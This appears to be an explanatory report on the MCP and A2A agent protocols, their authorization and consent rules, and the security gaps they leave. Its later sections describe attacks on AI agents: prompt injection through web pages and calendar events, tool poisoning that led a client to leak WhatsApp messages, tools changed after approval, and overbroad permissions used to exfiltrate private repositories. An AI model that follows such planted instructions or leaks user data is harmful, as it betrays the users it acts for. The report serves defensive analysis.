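# Interoperability and security standards for AI agents: what MCP, A2A and vulnerability catalogues each cover, and what they leave uncovered

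## Agents, tools, protocols and catalogues: the background

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Many of those steps are calls to tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment service. Since late 2024 much of the industry has converged on two open protocols: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects one agent to another. Security organisations publish catalogues of what can go wrong, including the OWASP list of agentic risks, the CVE register of software flaws and MITRE ATLAS, a collection of techniques for attacking AI systems.

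A bank that buys an agent may learn that it implements both MCP and A2A and has no open entry in any vulnerability catalogue, but still not know what would stop it from paying the wrong invoice.

### What happens when an agent uses a tool

A language model only produces output. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the Claude developer documentation, describes tool use as a contract between the application and the model. The developer specifies the available operations, the model determines when and how to call them, and other software executes them.

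Suppose a person asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment to Friday. The application sends the model this request with a description of each tool and the inputs it takes. The model responds with a structured tool request that contains the name of the calendar tool and Friday's date. The application runs the calendar query, adds the result to the conversation as text, and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model may then request an email to the dental practice, and the application runs that tool too. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool request, or until a length limit or a refusal ends the turn.

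The model never receives a tool's code, only the description the developer supplied and the results of its calls. Whoever runs the loop can intervene between a request and its execution, and that is not always the application's developer. Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers for web search and a few other tools, and the application usually receives the record of a call after it has finished.

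Tool results return as text in the same conversation as the user's request, so the model can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to compare three hotels, and one hotel's web page contains a line telling AI assistants to rank it first. If the model follows that line, the traveller gets a recommendation that the hotel wrote. The same mistake does more harm when the agent also has a tool for sending email or moving money.

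### Why shared protocols arose

Before there was a standard, a developer who wanted an AI application to read a ticketing system wrote a connector specifically for that application and that system. According to GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, by early 2023 developers were working with incompatible plug-ins and extensions, and their custom code often broke with the next model update.

If each of N applications needs its own connector to each of M tools, developers have to write N×M connectors. If everyone agrees on one protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, for a total of N+M implementations. In GitHub's example, connecting five AI applications to ten internal systems takes fifty integrations, each with its own login procedure and ways of failing. A shared protocol reduces the number to fifteen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) supplies the larger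 cases in the table.

| Applications (N) | Tools (M) | Connectors without a standard (N×M) | Implementations with one (N+M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 70 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 250 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 600 |

A standard also reduces the work of adding another system. In GitHub's case, an eleventh system would require one new implementation instead of five new connectors.

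These figures are upper bounds because they assume that every application needs every tool. The saving also depends on having many parties. A company with one application and ten tools of its own would write ten connectors without a protocol and eleven implementations with one. Its reason to adopt a standard would be to use servers that other people have already written.

Software developers had faced this problem before with code editors, each of which needed separate support for every programming language until the Language Server Protocol gave editors and language tools a common interface. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, who created MCP at Anthropic, said on the Latent Space podcast episode *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025) that they were heavily inspired by the Language Server Protocol.

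Connecting agents to each other poses a similar problem. Engineers in supply chain and financial services found that agents from different frameworks could not hand over work without custom code for each pairing, according to *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), an announcement by the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts both MCP and A2A. With ten frameworks, there are 45 possible pairings.

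A shared protocol changes who has to trust whom, and much of the security work on agents starts from that change. A developer who wrote a custom connector normally knew both of the systems it connected. Under a common standard, an application can load a tool from a developer its maker has never dealt with, and an agent can pass a task to an agent at another company.

### What each standard is for

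MCP connects agents to tools, and specifies how an application finds out which tools are available and how it calls them. A2A connects agents to each other, and specifies how one agent finds another, hands it a task and gets the result back. The catalogues name failures so that people in different organisations can tell whether they are discussing the same one. A risk list such as the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications ranks broad categories of failure. A CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, while CWE classifies the kinds of weakness behind such flaws. MITRE ATLAS describes what attackers do.

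MCP has three roles. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or a code editor. The server is the program that offers the tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the client is a part of the host that handles the connection to exactly one server. A2A has a client agent, which formulates the task, and a remote agent, which acts on it.

The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* justifies having two protocols by distinguishing tools from agents. It describes a tool as something with well-defined inputs and outputs that often completes its job in a single exchange, like a calculator or a weather lookup. An agent can plan, use several tools and keep up a long dialogue, and its behaviour is harder to predict. The document gives the example of a car repair shop staffed by AI agents. A customer uses A2A to tell the shop manager's agent about a rattling noise,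 and the agent replies by asking for a video. The mechanic's agent then uses MCP to read error codes from a diagnostic scanner and raise a lift. When it needs a part, it asks the supplier's agent over A2A.

The distinction between agents and tools is blurry. The A2A Project acknowledges that a remote agent could offer a well-defined skill through MCP, where it would look much like any other tool. A developer whose application calls a tool over MCP therefore cannot assume that the tool is a simple function.

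Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, reduce each protocol to the question its designers set out to answer. For MCP, the question is what an agent can do, and for A2A, it is which agent can handle a given task. Neither design starts from the question of whether anyone should do the task.

*InterSAGE* (2026) lists other related protocols, including AG-UI for connecting an agent to its user, the Agent Client Protocol for connecting a code editor to a coding agent, and the Agent Network Protocol for finding agents on open networks. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) adds the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, and Agentic Resource Discovery, which appeared in summer 2026. Branscombe also quotes an analyst who calls the situation a "land grab".

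### Where the two protocols came from and who owns them

MCP began in mid-2024, when Soria Parra was building internal developer tools at Anthropic and grew irritated at having to copy text back and forth between the company's desktop chat program and his code editor. He told Latent Space that he soon recognised an "M times N problem" and took the idea to Spahr-Summers. Anthropic released the protocol on 25 November 2024, with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the separate connector that every new data source had required.

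OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted MCP in early 2025, according to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A. Most servers at that time ran on the user's computer. A March 2025 revision of the protocol added authorization based on OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access. GitHub credits the OAuth work with making remote servers practical for companies. Remote servers also made identifying the caller far more important, because they may serve anybody rather than one person on a laptop.

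On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open source projects. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers at the time and named Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its top-tier members. The current version of the MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026.

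A2A is about five months younger than MCP. Google launched it on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies. In *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) described it as a complement to MCP that would let agents collaborate even when they share no memory, tools or context. This aim became the principle of opaque execution, under which an agent need not show others its reasoning, memory or tools. On 23 June 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025) announced that it had taken on the protocol, ending Google's sole ownership.

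For a few months A2A had a direct rival under the same roof. IBM Research had launched its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, a month before A2A appeared, and had donated it to the Linux Foundation almost at once. On 29 August 2025 Blair and Segal (2025), in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, announced that the two would merge. IBM's team began winding down its own protocol, and IBM took a seat on A2A's technical steering committee beside Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP. (The abbreviation ACP lives on in confusing ways, since the Agent Client Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol share it.)

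The first stable version, A2A 1.0, followed in March 2026. A month later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reported deployments in supply chain, financial services, insurance and IT operations. The figure of 150 comes from the foundation, which hosts the project, and counts organisations that support the standard but may not run it in production.

On 17 August 2026, A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio into the Agentic AI Foundation, which already housed MCP. The foundation had by then grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Both protocols now have the same neutral owner, though its main backers include large companies that sell agents and cloud services. It is unclear how much power this gives the foundation over any single vendor.

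### Terms for permission and obligation

Discussions of agent security lean on a few terms that sound alike or look like ordinary English.

Authentication means establishing who is making a request. A hotel clerk who checks a guest's passport is authenticating the guest. NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, so the term covers software as well as people.

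Authorization means deciding whether that party may do what it asks. One definition that NIST collects describes it as the process of verifying that a requested action or service "is approved". The clerk may be sure who the guest is and still refuse to open somebody else's room.

An access token is a credential that lets its holder use a service within a stated scope. Services usually issue tokens under OAuth, which Hardt (2012) specified in *OAuth 2.0* for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft of the next version, gives the example of a user who lets a printing service fetch photos from a photo-sharing site without handing over a password. The user logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server gives the printing service a token. The token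 can limit the printing service to the user's photos, but it does not specify which photos the user wants printed. Similarly, an agent with a valid token can stay within its scope while doing something its user never wanted.

Technical specifications use the capitalised words MUST, SHOULD and MAY to show how binding each rule is. The IETF's *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* defined them in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a valid reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional.

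In the Model Context Protocol specification, words such as "must" and "should" set formal requirement levels only when they appear in capitals. The specification's *Architecture* page states in lower case that client and server "must respect declared capabilities", so this "must" has only its ordinary English meaning. A vendor with a valid reason can leave out a safeguard marked with a capitalised SHOULD and still conform to the specification.

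## How MCP connects an agent to a tool

An MCP server can be local or remote. The host starts a local server as a program on the user's computer and usually exchanges messages with it over the program's standard input and output (stdio). A remote server runs on another machine and receives messages over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The 28 July 2026 version of MCP changed remote servers most. MCP's login procedure applies only to HTTP.

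### Finding out what a server offers

Suppose the person who wants to move a dentist's appointment keeps a calendar with a company that runs a remote MCP server. Once the host has the server's address, the host's client can send the server a `server/discover` request. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) requires every server to answer this request but does not require clients to send it. The answer lists the protocol versions the server supports, the features it offers, and the name and version of its software. It can also include plain-language instructions for how a model should use the server. The protocol does not verify the server's name, so clients should not base security decisions on it.

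The client next sends `tools/list`. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool's entry consists mainly of a name, a description and an input schema, which formally specifies the data the tool accepts. The calendar server might offer a tool named `move_event`, whose schema requires an event's identifier and new start time. The host passes these entries to the model. A developer can also add a schema for the tool's results and annotations about its behaviour, for instance that it only reads data. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

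Two users may get different lists of tools from the same server. For example, the calendar company can leave out `move_event` for a caller whose token permits only reading. It can also add or change tools after a user has reviewed them, in which case its server should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes.

Tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers connected to the same host can each offer a tool called `search`. The client then has to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix to each tool's name. The names that servers report for themselves are unsuitable as prefixes because two servers can report the same name.

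### One tool call, field by field

The model generates a call to `move_event` with Friday's date, and the client turns that into an HTTP message. The lines at the top are headers. The part in braces is the body, written in JSON, a text format for labelled data.

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: move_event
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
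Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "move_event",
    "arguments": {
      "event_id": "evt_dentist",
      "new_start": "2026-12-11T10:00"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
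      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "DiaryAgent", "version": "1.0"}
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | What it does |
|---|---|
| `POST /mcp` | Sends the message to the server's single MCP address |
| `Authorization` | Presents the access token, if the server requires one |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Repeat the operation and the tool's name outside the body |
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | Repeats the protocol version outside the body |
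| `Accept` | Tells the server that the client can read either a single reply or a stream of messages |
| `Content-Type` | Marks the body as JSON |
| `jsonrpc` | Names the message format, JSON-RPC 2.0 |
| `id` | Lets the client match the reply to the request |
| `method` | Names the operation, here a tool call |
| `name`, `arguments` | Name the tool and give the inputs that the model chose |
| `protocolVersion` | Gives the version of MCP that governs this request |
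| `clientCapabilities` | Lists what the client can do for the server, here putting a question to the user |
| `clientInfo` | Gives the client's own name and version, which the protocol does not verify |

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) describes the headers, and its *Overview* (2026) describes the fields under `_meta`. A server must reject a request whose `_meta` lacks the protocol version or the client's capabilities. The sample request in Model Context Protocol's launch announcement (2026) leaves out both, so a server that follows the specification would reject it.

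The version, the operation and the tool's name each appear in both the headers and the body. Many companies put a gateway between their agents and outside servers, and the headers let the gateway identify which tool an agent is calling without reading the body. If the copies differed, the gateway might approve a harmless tool named in the header while the server ran another one named in the body. Servers that process the body must therefore compare the copies and reject any mismatch.

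A gateway that reads only headers gets the tool's name but not its inputs. The server's developer can mark individual inputs to be copied into headers if they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. Unless the calendar company has marked `new_start`, the gateway could block every call to `move_event` but could not allow a move to Friday and refuse one to Sunday.

If the call succeeds, the server returns a result with the same `id`, a marker that the result is complete, and content such as a line of text confirming the new time. The server reports failures in two ways. If the requested date has already passed, it returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, which the client should give to the model so it can try another date. If the tool does not exist, the server returns a protocol error, which a model is less likely to be able to fix.

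For slow jobs, the server can keep the reply open as a stream and report progress. If the client closes the stream, the server must treat the request as cancelled and should stop work as soon as practical. If the stream breaks by accident, the client must send the call again as a new request with a new `id`, according to the changelog for the new version of Model Context Protocol. The server may already have done the work by then, and the new `id` does not identify the call as a repeat, so a tool that pays invoices needs its own safeguard against paying twice.

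### When the server needs an answer from the user

Suppose the calendar already has a meeting at ten on Friday and the server should ask before double-booking. A server may not send requests of its own. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes what happens instead:

1. The server ends the call with an unfinished result, marked `input_required`, which contains the question and a schema for the answer.
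2. The client puts the question to the user.
3. The client sends the original call again under a new `id`, with the answer attached.
4. The server finishes the job, or asks again if something is still missing.

The second call may reach a different copy of the server, which has no record of the first. The server can therefore send the client a block of text called `requestState`, containing whatever it needs to resume, and the client must return it unchanged. A malicious client could alter this text, for instance to gain access the user does not have, so servers must treat it as if an attacker controlled it. If the text affects permissions, servers must add a cryptographic check and reject any text that fails it.

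Servers should also tie the text to one user and one request, and make it expire soon. A client could still submit it twice before it expires, so a server that redeems gift vouchers, for example, has to keep its own record of which ones it has redeemed.

In the Model Context Protocol announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said the mechanism would let the company's tools check with the user before running a query that deletes data. The request appears only if the server's developer wrote it and the client supports the mechanism. The specification also lets the client gather the answer "from the user or other sources", so an answer marked `accept` does not show the server whether a person gave it.

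Model Context Protocol (2026) spelled the marker `inputRequired` in its May post introducing the release candidate, but the final text spells it differently. Clients must treat an unknown marker as invalid, so a server that uses the earlier spelling will fail with a client that follows the final text.

### From sessions to self-contained requests

In the November 2025 version of MCP, a client had to begin with a handshake, sending its protocol version and capabilities once. The server could then assign a session ID, which the client repeated on every later request. This ID tied the client to the copy of the server that issued it, so a company running many copies needed a shared store of sessions and routing that sent each client back to the same copy. The July 2026 version removed the handshake and the session. Each request now contains everything a server needs to process it, so any copy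 can answer.

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Mandatory handshake | No handshake, optional `server/discover` |
| Continuity between calls | Session number, if the server assigned one | No session; the server issues its own identifiers |
| Server needs input from the user | Server sends the client a request | Server returns an unfinished result and the client repeats the call |
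| Broken response stream | Client could resume it | Client must send a new request |

Many tools still need to keep information between calls. A shop's server, for example, has to track which basket an item goes into. The Model Context Protocol specification suggests that the server offer a tool that creates a basket and returns an identifier, called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. Model Context Protocol's post on the release candidate argues that this is often better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle, reason about it and use it with several tools.

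However, the handle becomes ordinary text in the model's conversation. If a server accepts a handle without checking who sent it, anyone who obtains the handle can open the basket. The specification advises servers to check the caller's permission on every call. It advises servers without a login to make handles hard to guess and let them expire. The specification labels this advice non-normative. The binding rule is that servers must "implement proper access controls", but the page does not define "proper".

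Akamai, which sells network security services, examined the release candidate and found that the redesign had eliminated protocol session hijacking and unsolicited prompts to users. The final text makes the checks on headers, tokens and `requestState` mandatory, so Akamai went too far in concluding that responsibility for building critical security boundaries now lay entirely with developers. It is right about stored state, however, because developers have to design that protection themselves. Townsend, who reported on the analysis for the trade publication SecurityWeek, expected companies' own developers and security teams to have much to learn over the following twelve months.

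The two versions will coexist for some time. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still rolling out across the company's products. The project has also promised to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. That period now applies to sampling, which lets a server request text generated by the client's model.

### How a client gets an access token

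The token in the calendar request comes from an authorization server, which logs the user in and issues tokens. The calendar company may run one itself or rely on another company's. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) set out the procedure:

1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses with code 401, which in HTTP means a missing or invalid login. The refusal can give the address of a metadata file and the permissions that the client needs.
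2. The client reads the file, which names at least one authorization server. If the refusal gave no address, the client looks in standard places on the MCP server.
3. The client fetches the authorization server's description of itself and checks that the issuer named there is the one it looked up.
4. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server, where the user logs in and approves the access.
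5. The browser returns to the client with a code, and the client exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The client presents the token in the `Authorization` header of every request, and never in the web address.

Someone who intercepts an authorization code could try to redeem it. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to use an OAuth safeguard called PKCE. The client creates a secret before the login, sends the authorization server only a scrambled form of it, and reveals the secret when redeeming the code. The code cannot be redeemed without the secret. If an authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE, the client must refuse to continue.

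If the token only permits reading the calendar, the server should refuse `move_event` with code 403 and name the missing permission. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that covers both the old permissions and the new one. This spares the user repeated interruptions, but permissions accumulate. An agent that needed write access to move one appointment may still have it when it reads the next email.

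The first request for permissions can also be broader than necessary. If the server's refusal doesn't list the permissions needed, the client asks for all those on the server's published list. According to the specification, that list is meant to be the minimum for basic use, but the server's developer decides what goes on it.

### Binding a token to its intended server

Suppose an employee's agent uses the company calendar and a restaurant-booking server from an unfamiliar developer, and both accept logins from the same authorization server. If the same token worked for both, the developer could use the token sent to the booking server to read the calendar.

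RFC 8707, an IETF standard called *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, addresses this by having the client name the intended server. MCP clients must include the MCP server's address both when they send the user to log in and when they exchange the resulting authorization code for a token. The authorization server can then write that address into the token as its audience. An MCP server must check that a token was meant for it and reject any other. In the example, the calendar server would reject a token that named the booking server.

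The protection depends on the client, the authorization server and the MCP server. The client must send the address even if the authorization server ignores it, but according to the specification, the binding works only when the authorization server supports it. If an MCP server cannot find its own address in a token, it must confirm another way that the token is meant for it, or reject the token.

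A related rule forbids an MCP server that calls another service from forwarding the token it received from the agent. If the calendar server needs to look up a colleague in a staff directory, it must obtain a separate token for the directory.

### Checking who issued the code

An agent may be connected to a dozen MCP servers, each of which names its own authorization server, and an attacker could control one of those authorization servers. In a mix-up attack, the attacker confuses the client about which authorization server it is using. The user logs in at a legitimate authorization server, which issues an authorization code, and the client sends that code to the attacker. The MCP release-candidate post describes this class of attack as more prevalent in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers.

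RFC 9207 is the IETF standard for preventing mix-up attacks. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer name of the authorization server it has chosen. The honest server includes its own issuer name in the `iss` field of the response that contains the code. The client compares the two names character by character. If they differ, it must reject the response and not send the code anywhere.

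The final text still leaves a gap because it requires clients to check `iss` whenever it is present but only recommends that authorization servers send it. If a server advertises the field but omits it, the client must reject the response. If the server neither advertises nor sends it, the client proceeds without the check. The MCP project expects a later revision to make the field mandatory.

### How an unfamiliar client identifies itself

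An authorization server must also identify the application asking for access, so it can show the user a name and send the code back to the right place. In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers the application with each authorization server beforehand. This works badly for MCP, where an application may connect to a server its developer has never heard of.

MCP's earlier method was Dynamic Client Registration, in which the application registers itself automatically with an authorization server and receives an identifier valid only there. The application therefore has to keep a separate record for each authorization server and register again if an MCP server switches to a different one.

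Under the replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents, an application's identifier is a web address that its developer controls. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* describes the file at that address, which gives the application's name and the places to which an authorization server may return the user. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the identifier inside matches the file's address exactly. The same identifier works everywhere because each authorization server can look it up when needed.

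The Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025 already ranked metadata documents ahead of dynamic registration, and the July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration. Applications should still prefer credentials from an earlier manual registration if they have them. Dynamic registration remains available for authorization servers that support no newer method.

A metadata document shows that somebody controls a web address, so a company can use it to accept only certain domains. It cannot by itself stop a program on the user's computer from posing as a well-known desktop application, because desktop applications receive their codes at a local address that any program might use. Authorization servers must therefore show the user where the code will go, and should add a warning when the only destination is the user's own machine.

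### Servers without a login

The Model Context Protocol makes authorization as a whole OPTIONAL. HTTP servers that support it SHOULD follow the procedure above, and clients and servers MAY agree on a different method. Under a separate rule, HTTP servers SHOULD authenticate every connection. A developer with a valid reason can therefore publish a remote server that anybody can call and still conform. The specification applies the same rules to a weather forecast server, where open access may be reasonable, and to a payroll server.

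Local servers that use stdio SHOULD NOT follow the OAuth procedure. They instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. The credential is often a key that the user has pasted into a configuration file. MCP then provides no login page or approval screen, and it does not bind the key to one server. The key gives whatever access the issuing service allows.

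A local server can also use HTTP, but then a web page in the user's browser might reach it. Like all HTTP servers, it must check where each connection originates, and it should accept connections only from the same computer.

### Consent, privacy and tool safety

A valid token for the calendar does not show that the user agreed to move this appointment. The specification relies on the host for that.

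Model Context Protocol's draft overview for the July 2026 version sets out principles of consent, privacy and tool safety. Users must understand and agree to all access to their data and all operations. Hosts must get explicit consent before exposing a user's data to a server, and must not send data from a server elsewhere without consent. They must also get consent before invoking any tool, since a tool can run arbitrary code. The November 2025 version already included the principle of user consent (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

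These sentences use "must" in lower case, so they are not formal requirements. The same overview says that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that developers build consent screens and access controls into their applications. The formal rules on the *Tools* page are stricter for servers than for user-facing applications.

| Safeguard | Who is responsible | Level |
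|---|---|---|
| Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs | Server | MUST |
| Let a person refuse a tool call | Application | SHOULD |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | SHOULD |
| Show the user a tool's inputs before calling it | Client | SHOULD |
| Check results before giving them to the model | Client | SHOULD |
| Keep a log of tool use | Client | SHOULD |
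| Get explicit consent before invoking any tool | Host | "must" in lower case |

Neither the client nor the server can observe enough to enforce more. The client receives the result of a call but no record of what else the server did with the data. The calendar server receives a `move_event` request with no field recording whether a person approved the change, so a host that asks its user about every call can send the same request as one that approves every call automatically.

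## What goes wrong between agents and tools

The US National Security Agency (NSA) helps secure government networks. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet published in May, concludes that MCP spread faster than its security model developed. In the agency's view, the safety of a deployment depends more on careful implementation than on the protocol's guarantees. A deployment could meet every MUST requirement in the July 2026 specification and still be open to most of the failures the sheet describes.

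### Ordinary software flaws

Many servers pass tool-call inputs to a more powerful program, such as a database or the operating system's command line. In a command injection attack, the attacker controls one of those inputs and words it so that the program runs part of it as a command. The NSA reports that open-source MCP agents exposed sensitive server data because they executed inputs without checking them.

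Server-side request forgery exploits tools that fetch web addresses. The attacker supplies an address inside the server's network, and the server retrieves something an outsider could not reach, such as cloud account credentials. Mohiuddin's individual IETF draft, which is not a standard, cites public reports of this flaw in a server from MCP's repository and in Microsoft's browser-automation server.

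CVE-2025-49596 affected MCP Inspector, Anthropic's program for testing servers during development. The program accepted unverified inputs, so an attacker could run code on the machine by sending crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

MCP servers must validate all tool inputs, and a server that did would block most of these attacks. However, the rule doesn't specify how to validate them. Checking inputs against a schema is not enough, because an address inside a company's network can be well-formed and pass the check. The rule also applies to servers but not to development tools like Inspector, whose users needed the patch.

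An attacker may not need to exploit a flaw in a local server. The server runs with the same privileges as the client, so whoever controls the downloaded package can read the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, written for the November 2025 version, requires clients with one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get their approval. It only recommends a sandbox to limit the files and network addresses the server can reach. The sandbox is the stronger protection, because users can tell little from a command about what a package will do.

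The July 2026 version of MCP gives server developers more inputs they can't trust. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri point out in *The New MCP Specification* that a client can add its own fields to a request's `_meta` object, including a claim to be an administrator. These fields are unsigned, so a server that relied on them could give a customer's data to a stranger. They also warn that a client can start a resource-intensive background task and disconnect, leaving the server to do the work.

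### Misleading tool descriptions

A model chooses tools by their descriptions, so an attacker who runs a server can put instructions to the model in a description, a technique known as tool poisoning.

The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted third-party WhatsApp server and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval, while the WhatsApp server only carried out the client's requests.

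MCP compliance would not prevent this. The malicious server can send a valid tool list, and the specification only recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before each call. The rule on untrusted annotations does not cover descriptions, which the model needs to choose a tool.

Annotations can mislead too. A March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a server that marks a tool as read-only but deletes the user's files. If a tool has no annotations, clients should assume it can make destructive changes and reach outside systems. A false annotation is therefore worse than none, since it may lead a client to skip a confirmation.

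Prompt injection can also come through a legitimate server that returns text someone else wrote. Researchers demonstrated this using an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The attacker only had to put malicious text in the description of a Google Calendar event. The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but it does not explain how to distinguish an attack from an ordinary calendar entry, which may also contain an instruction such as "bring your passport".

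The writer Simon Willison identified a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A user can assemble all three by connecting several servers that each look harmless.

### Tools that change after approval

The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use. A user who read the description carefully before approving it would have seen no sign of the attack.

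The NSA found that developers can often change what an approved server does, or which data it reaches, without new approval. Many of these changes are ordinary improvements, so clients cannot treat every update as an attack.

The Model Context Protocol specification now forbids a server from varying its set of tools between connections or as a side effect of other requests. A switch triggered by the second use arguably breaks that rule, but a malicious developer has no reason to obey it. The set may still change over time, and no rule on tool lists requires the client to ask the user for approval again. Even a client that compared every tool description with the approved one would not detect a change to the code if the description stayed the same.

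### Name collisions

Some applications look up tools by name in public registries or among modules on the user's computer. An attacker who publishes a tool under a familiar name can make these applications load the wrong code. The NSA cites research showing that clients often cannot specify a unique tool or a strict rule for choosing between two tools with the same name. A response from an outside server can then override a legitimate tool.

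MCP recommends (with a SHOULD) but does not require that clients distinguish tools from different servers. Doing so would largely prevent direct mix-ups, because the client would send each call to the tool the model selected. The model may still select the wrong tool if two have similar names and descriptions.

### Permissions broader than the task

In the NSA's GitHub example, a server gives an agent access to a user's code repositories. The user grants blanket access, which can cover both private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could read sensitive material from a private repository and publish it in a public one without the user realising.

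Narrower permissions would help here, but binding the token to its intended server does not, because the agent uses the right token at the right server. The Model Context Protocol's list of common mistakes includes using a single permission for full access and bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts. But a client cannot ask for access to just one repository if the smallest permission that the server's developer offers covers all of them.

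MCP's rules provide more protection against the related "confused deputy" attack. Some MCP servers connect their clients to another service under a single shared identity. If that service remembers that a user once approved this identity, an attacker's client may be able to use that approval. The guidance requires these servers to record consent separately for each client before contacting the other service, which prevents the attack if the developer implements it correctly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* for the current version still covers the attack, although MCP has deprecated the registration method involved.

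### Missing logs

Poor logging can hide what happened after an attacker got in. The NSA found that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. A company investigating the GitHub attack would need to know which tool read the private repository, what inputs it received and whose credentials it used.

Compliance does not guarantee such a record, since logging tool use is only a recommendation for clients. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) documents fields for trace identifiers, which help companies match records of the same request across different systems. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) calls this trace context "really an audit spine", but that overstates what the identifiers do, because they only connect records that somebody has chosen to keep. The July version also deprecates MCP's Logging feature and suggests other logging systems in its place.

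### How common the failures are

Two studies from 2026 examined remote servers on the public internet. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an MCP handshake and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid response. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% relied on a fixed token or key.

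The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations that did not seem to contain sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer system that let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses. So the 40.55% overstates how many servers put real data at risk, although the study does not establish by how much.

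Zhou and colleagues also tested the login procedures of 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. On 114 servers, anyone could register an application and choose the address where it received authorization codes. An attacker who tricked a user into approving such an application could take over the user's access. On 81 servers, a client could skip or weaken PKCE, the safeguard against stolen codes. The work led to nine CVE numbers.

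The researchers tested only OAuth servers that supported Dynamic Client Registration, which lets applications register themselves, and they had to leave out 316 with strict corporate access controls. The 119 are therefore not a random sample of OAuth servers, and the 316 left out were probably better protected.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) examined security flaws beyond those in logins. Padilla, an independent security researcher, gathered addresses from eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 live servers and ran automated tests on 414 of them. Padilla found 68 reportable flaws, including a database injection and a request forgery that targeted cloud credentials. Nineteen were public when the paper appeared, and the rest were still under embargo.

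*Exposed by Design* reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but many of these required fixed tokens or keys, so the share open to anyone was smaller. The one scan that counted servers requiring no credentials found 106 out of 464, or about 23%. Padilla also excluded servers that returned an authentication error on first contact, which probably removed many of those with the strictest logins.

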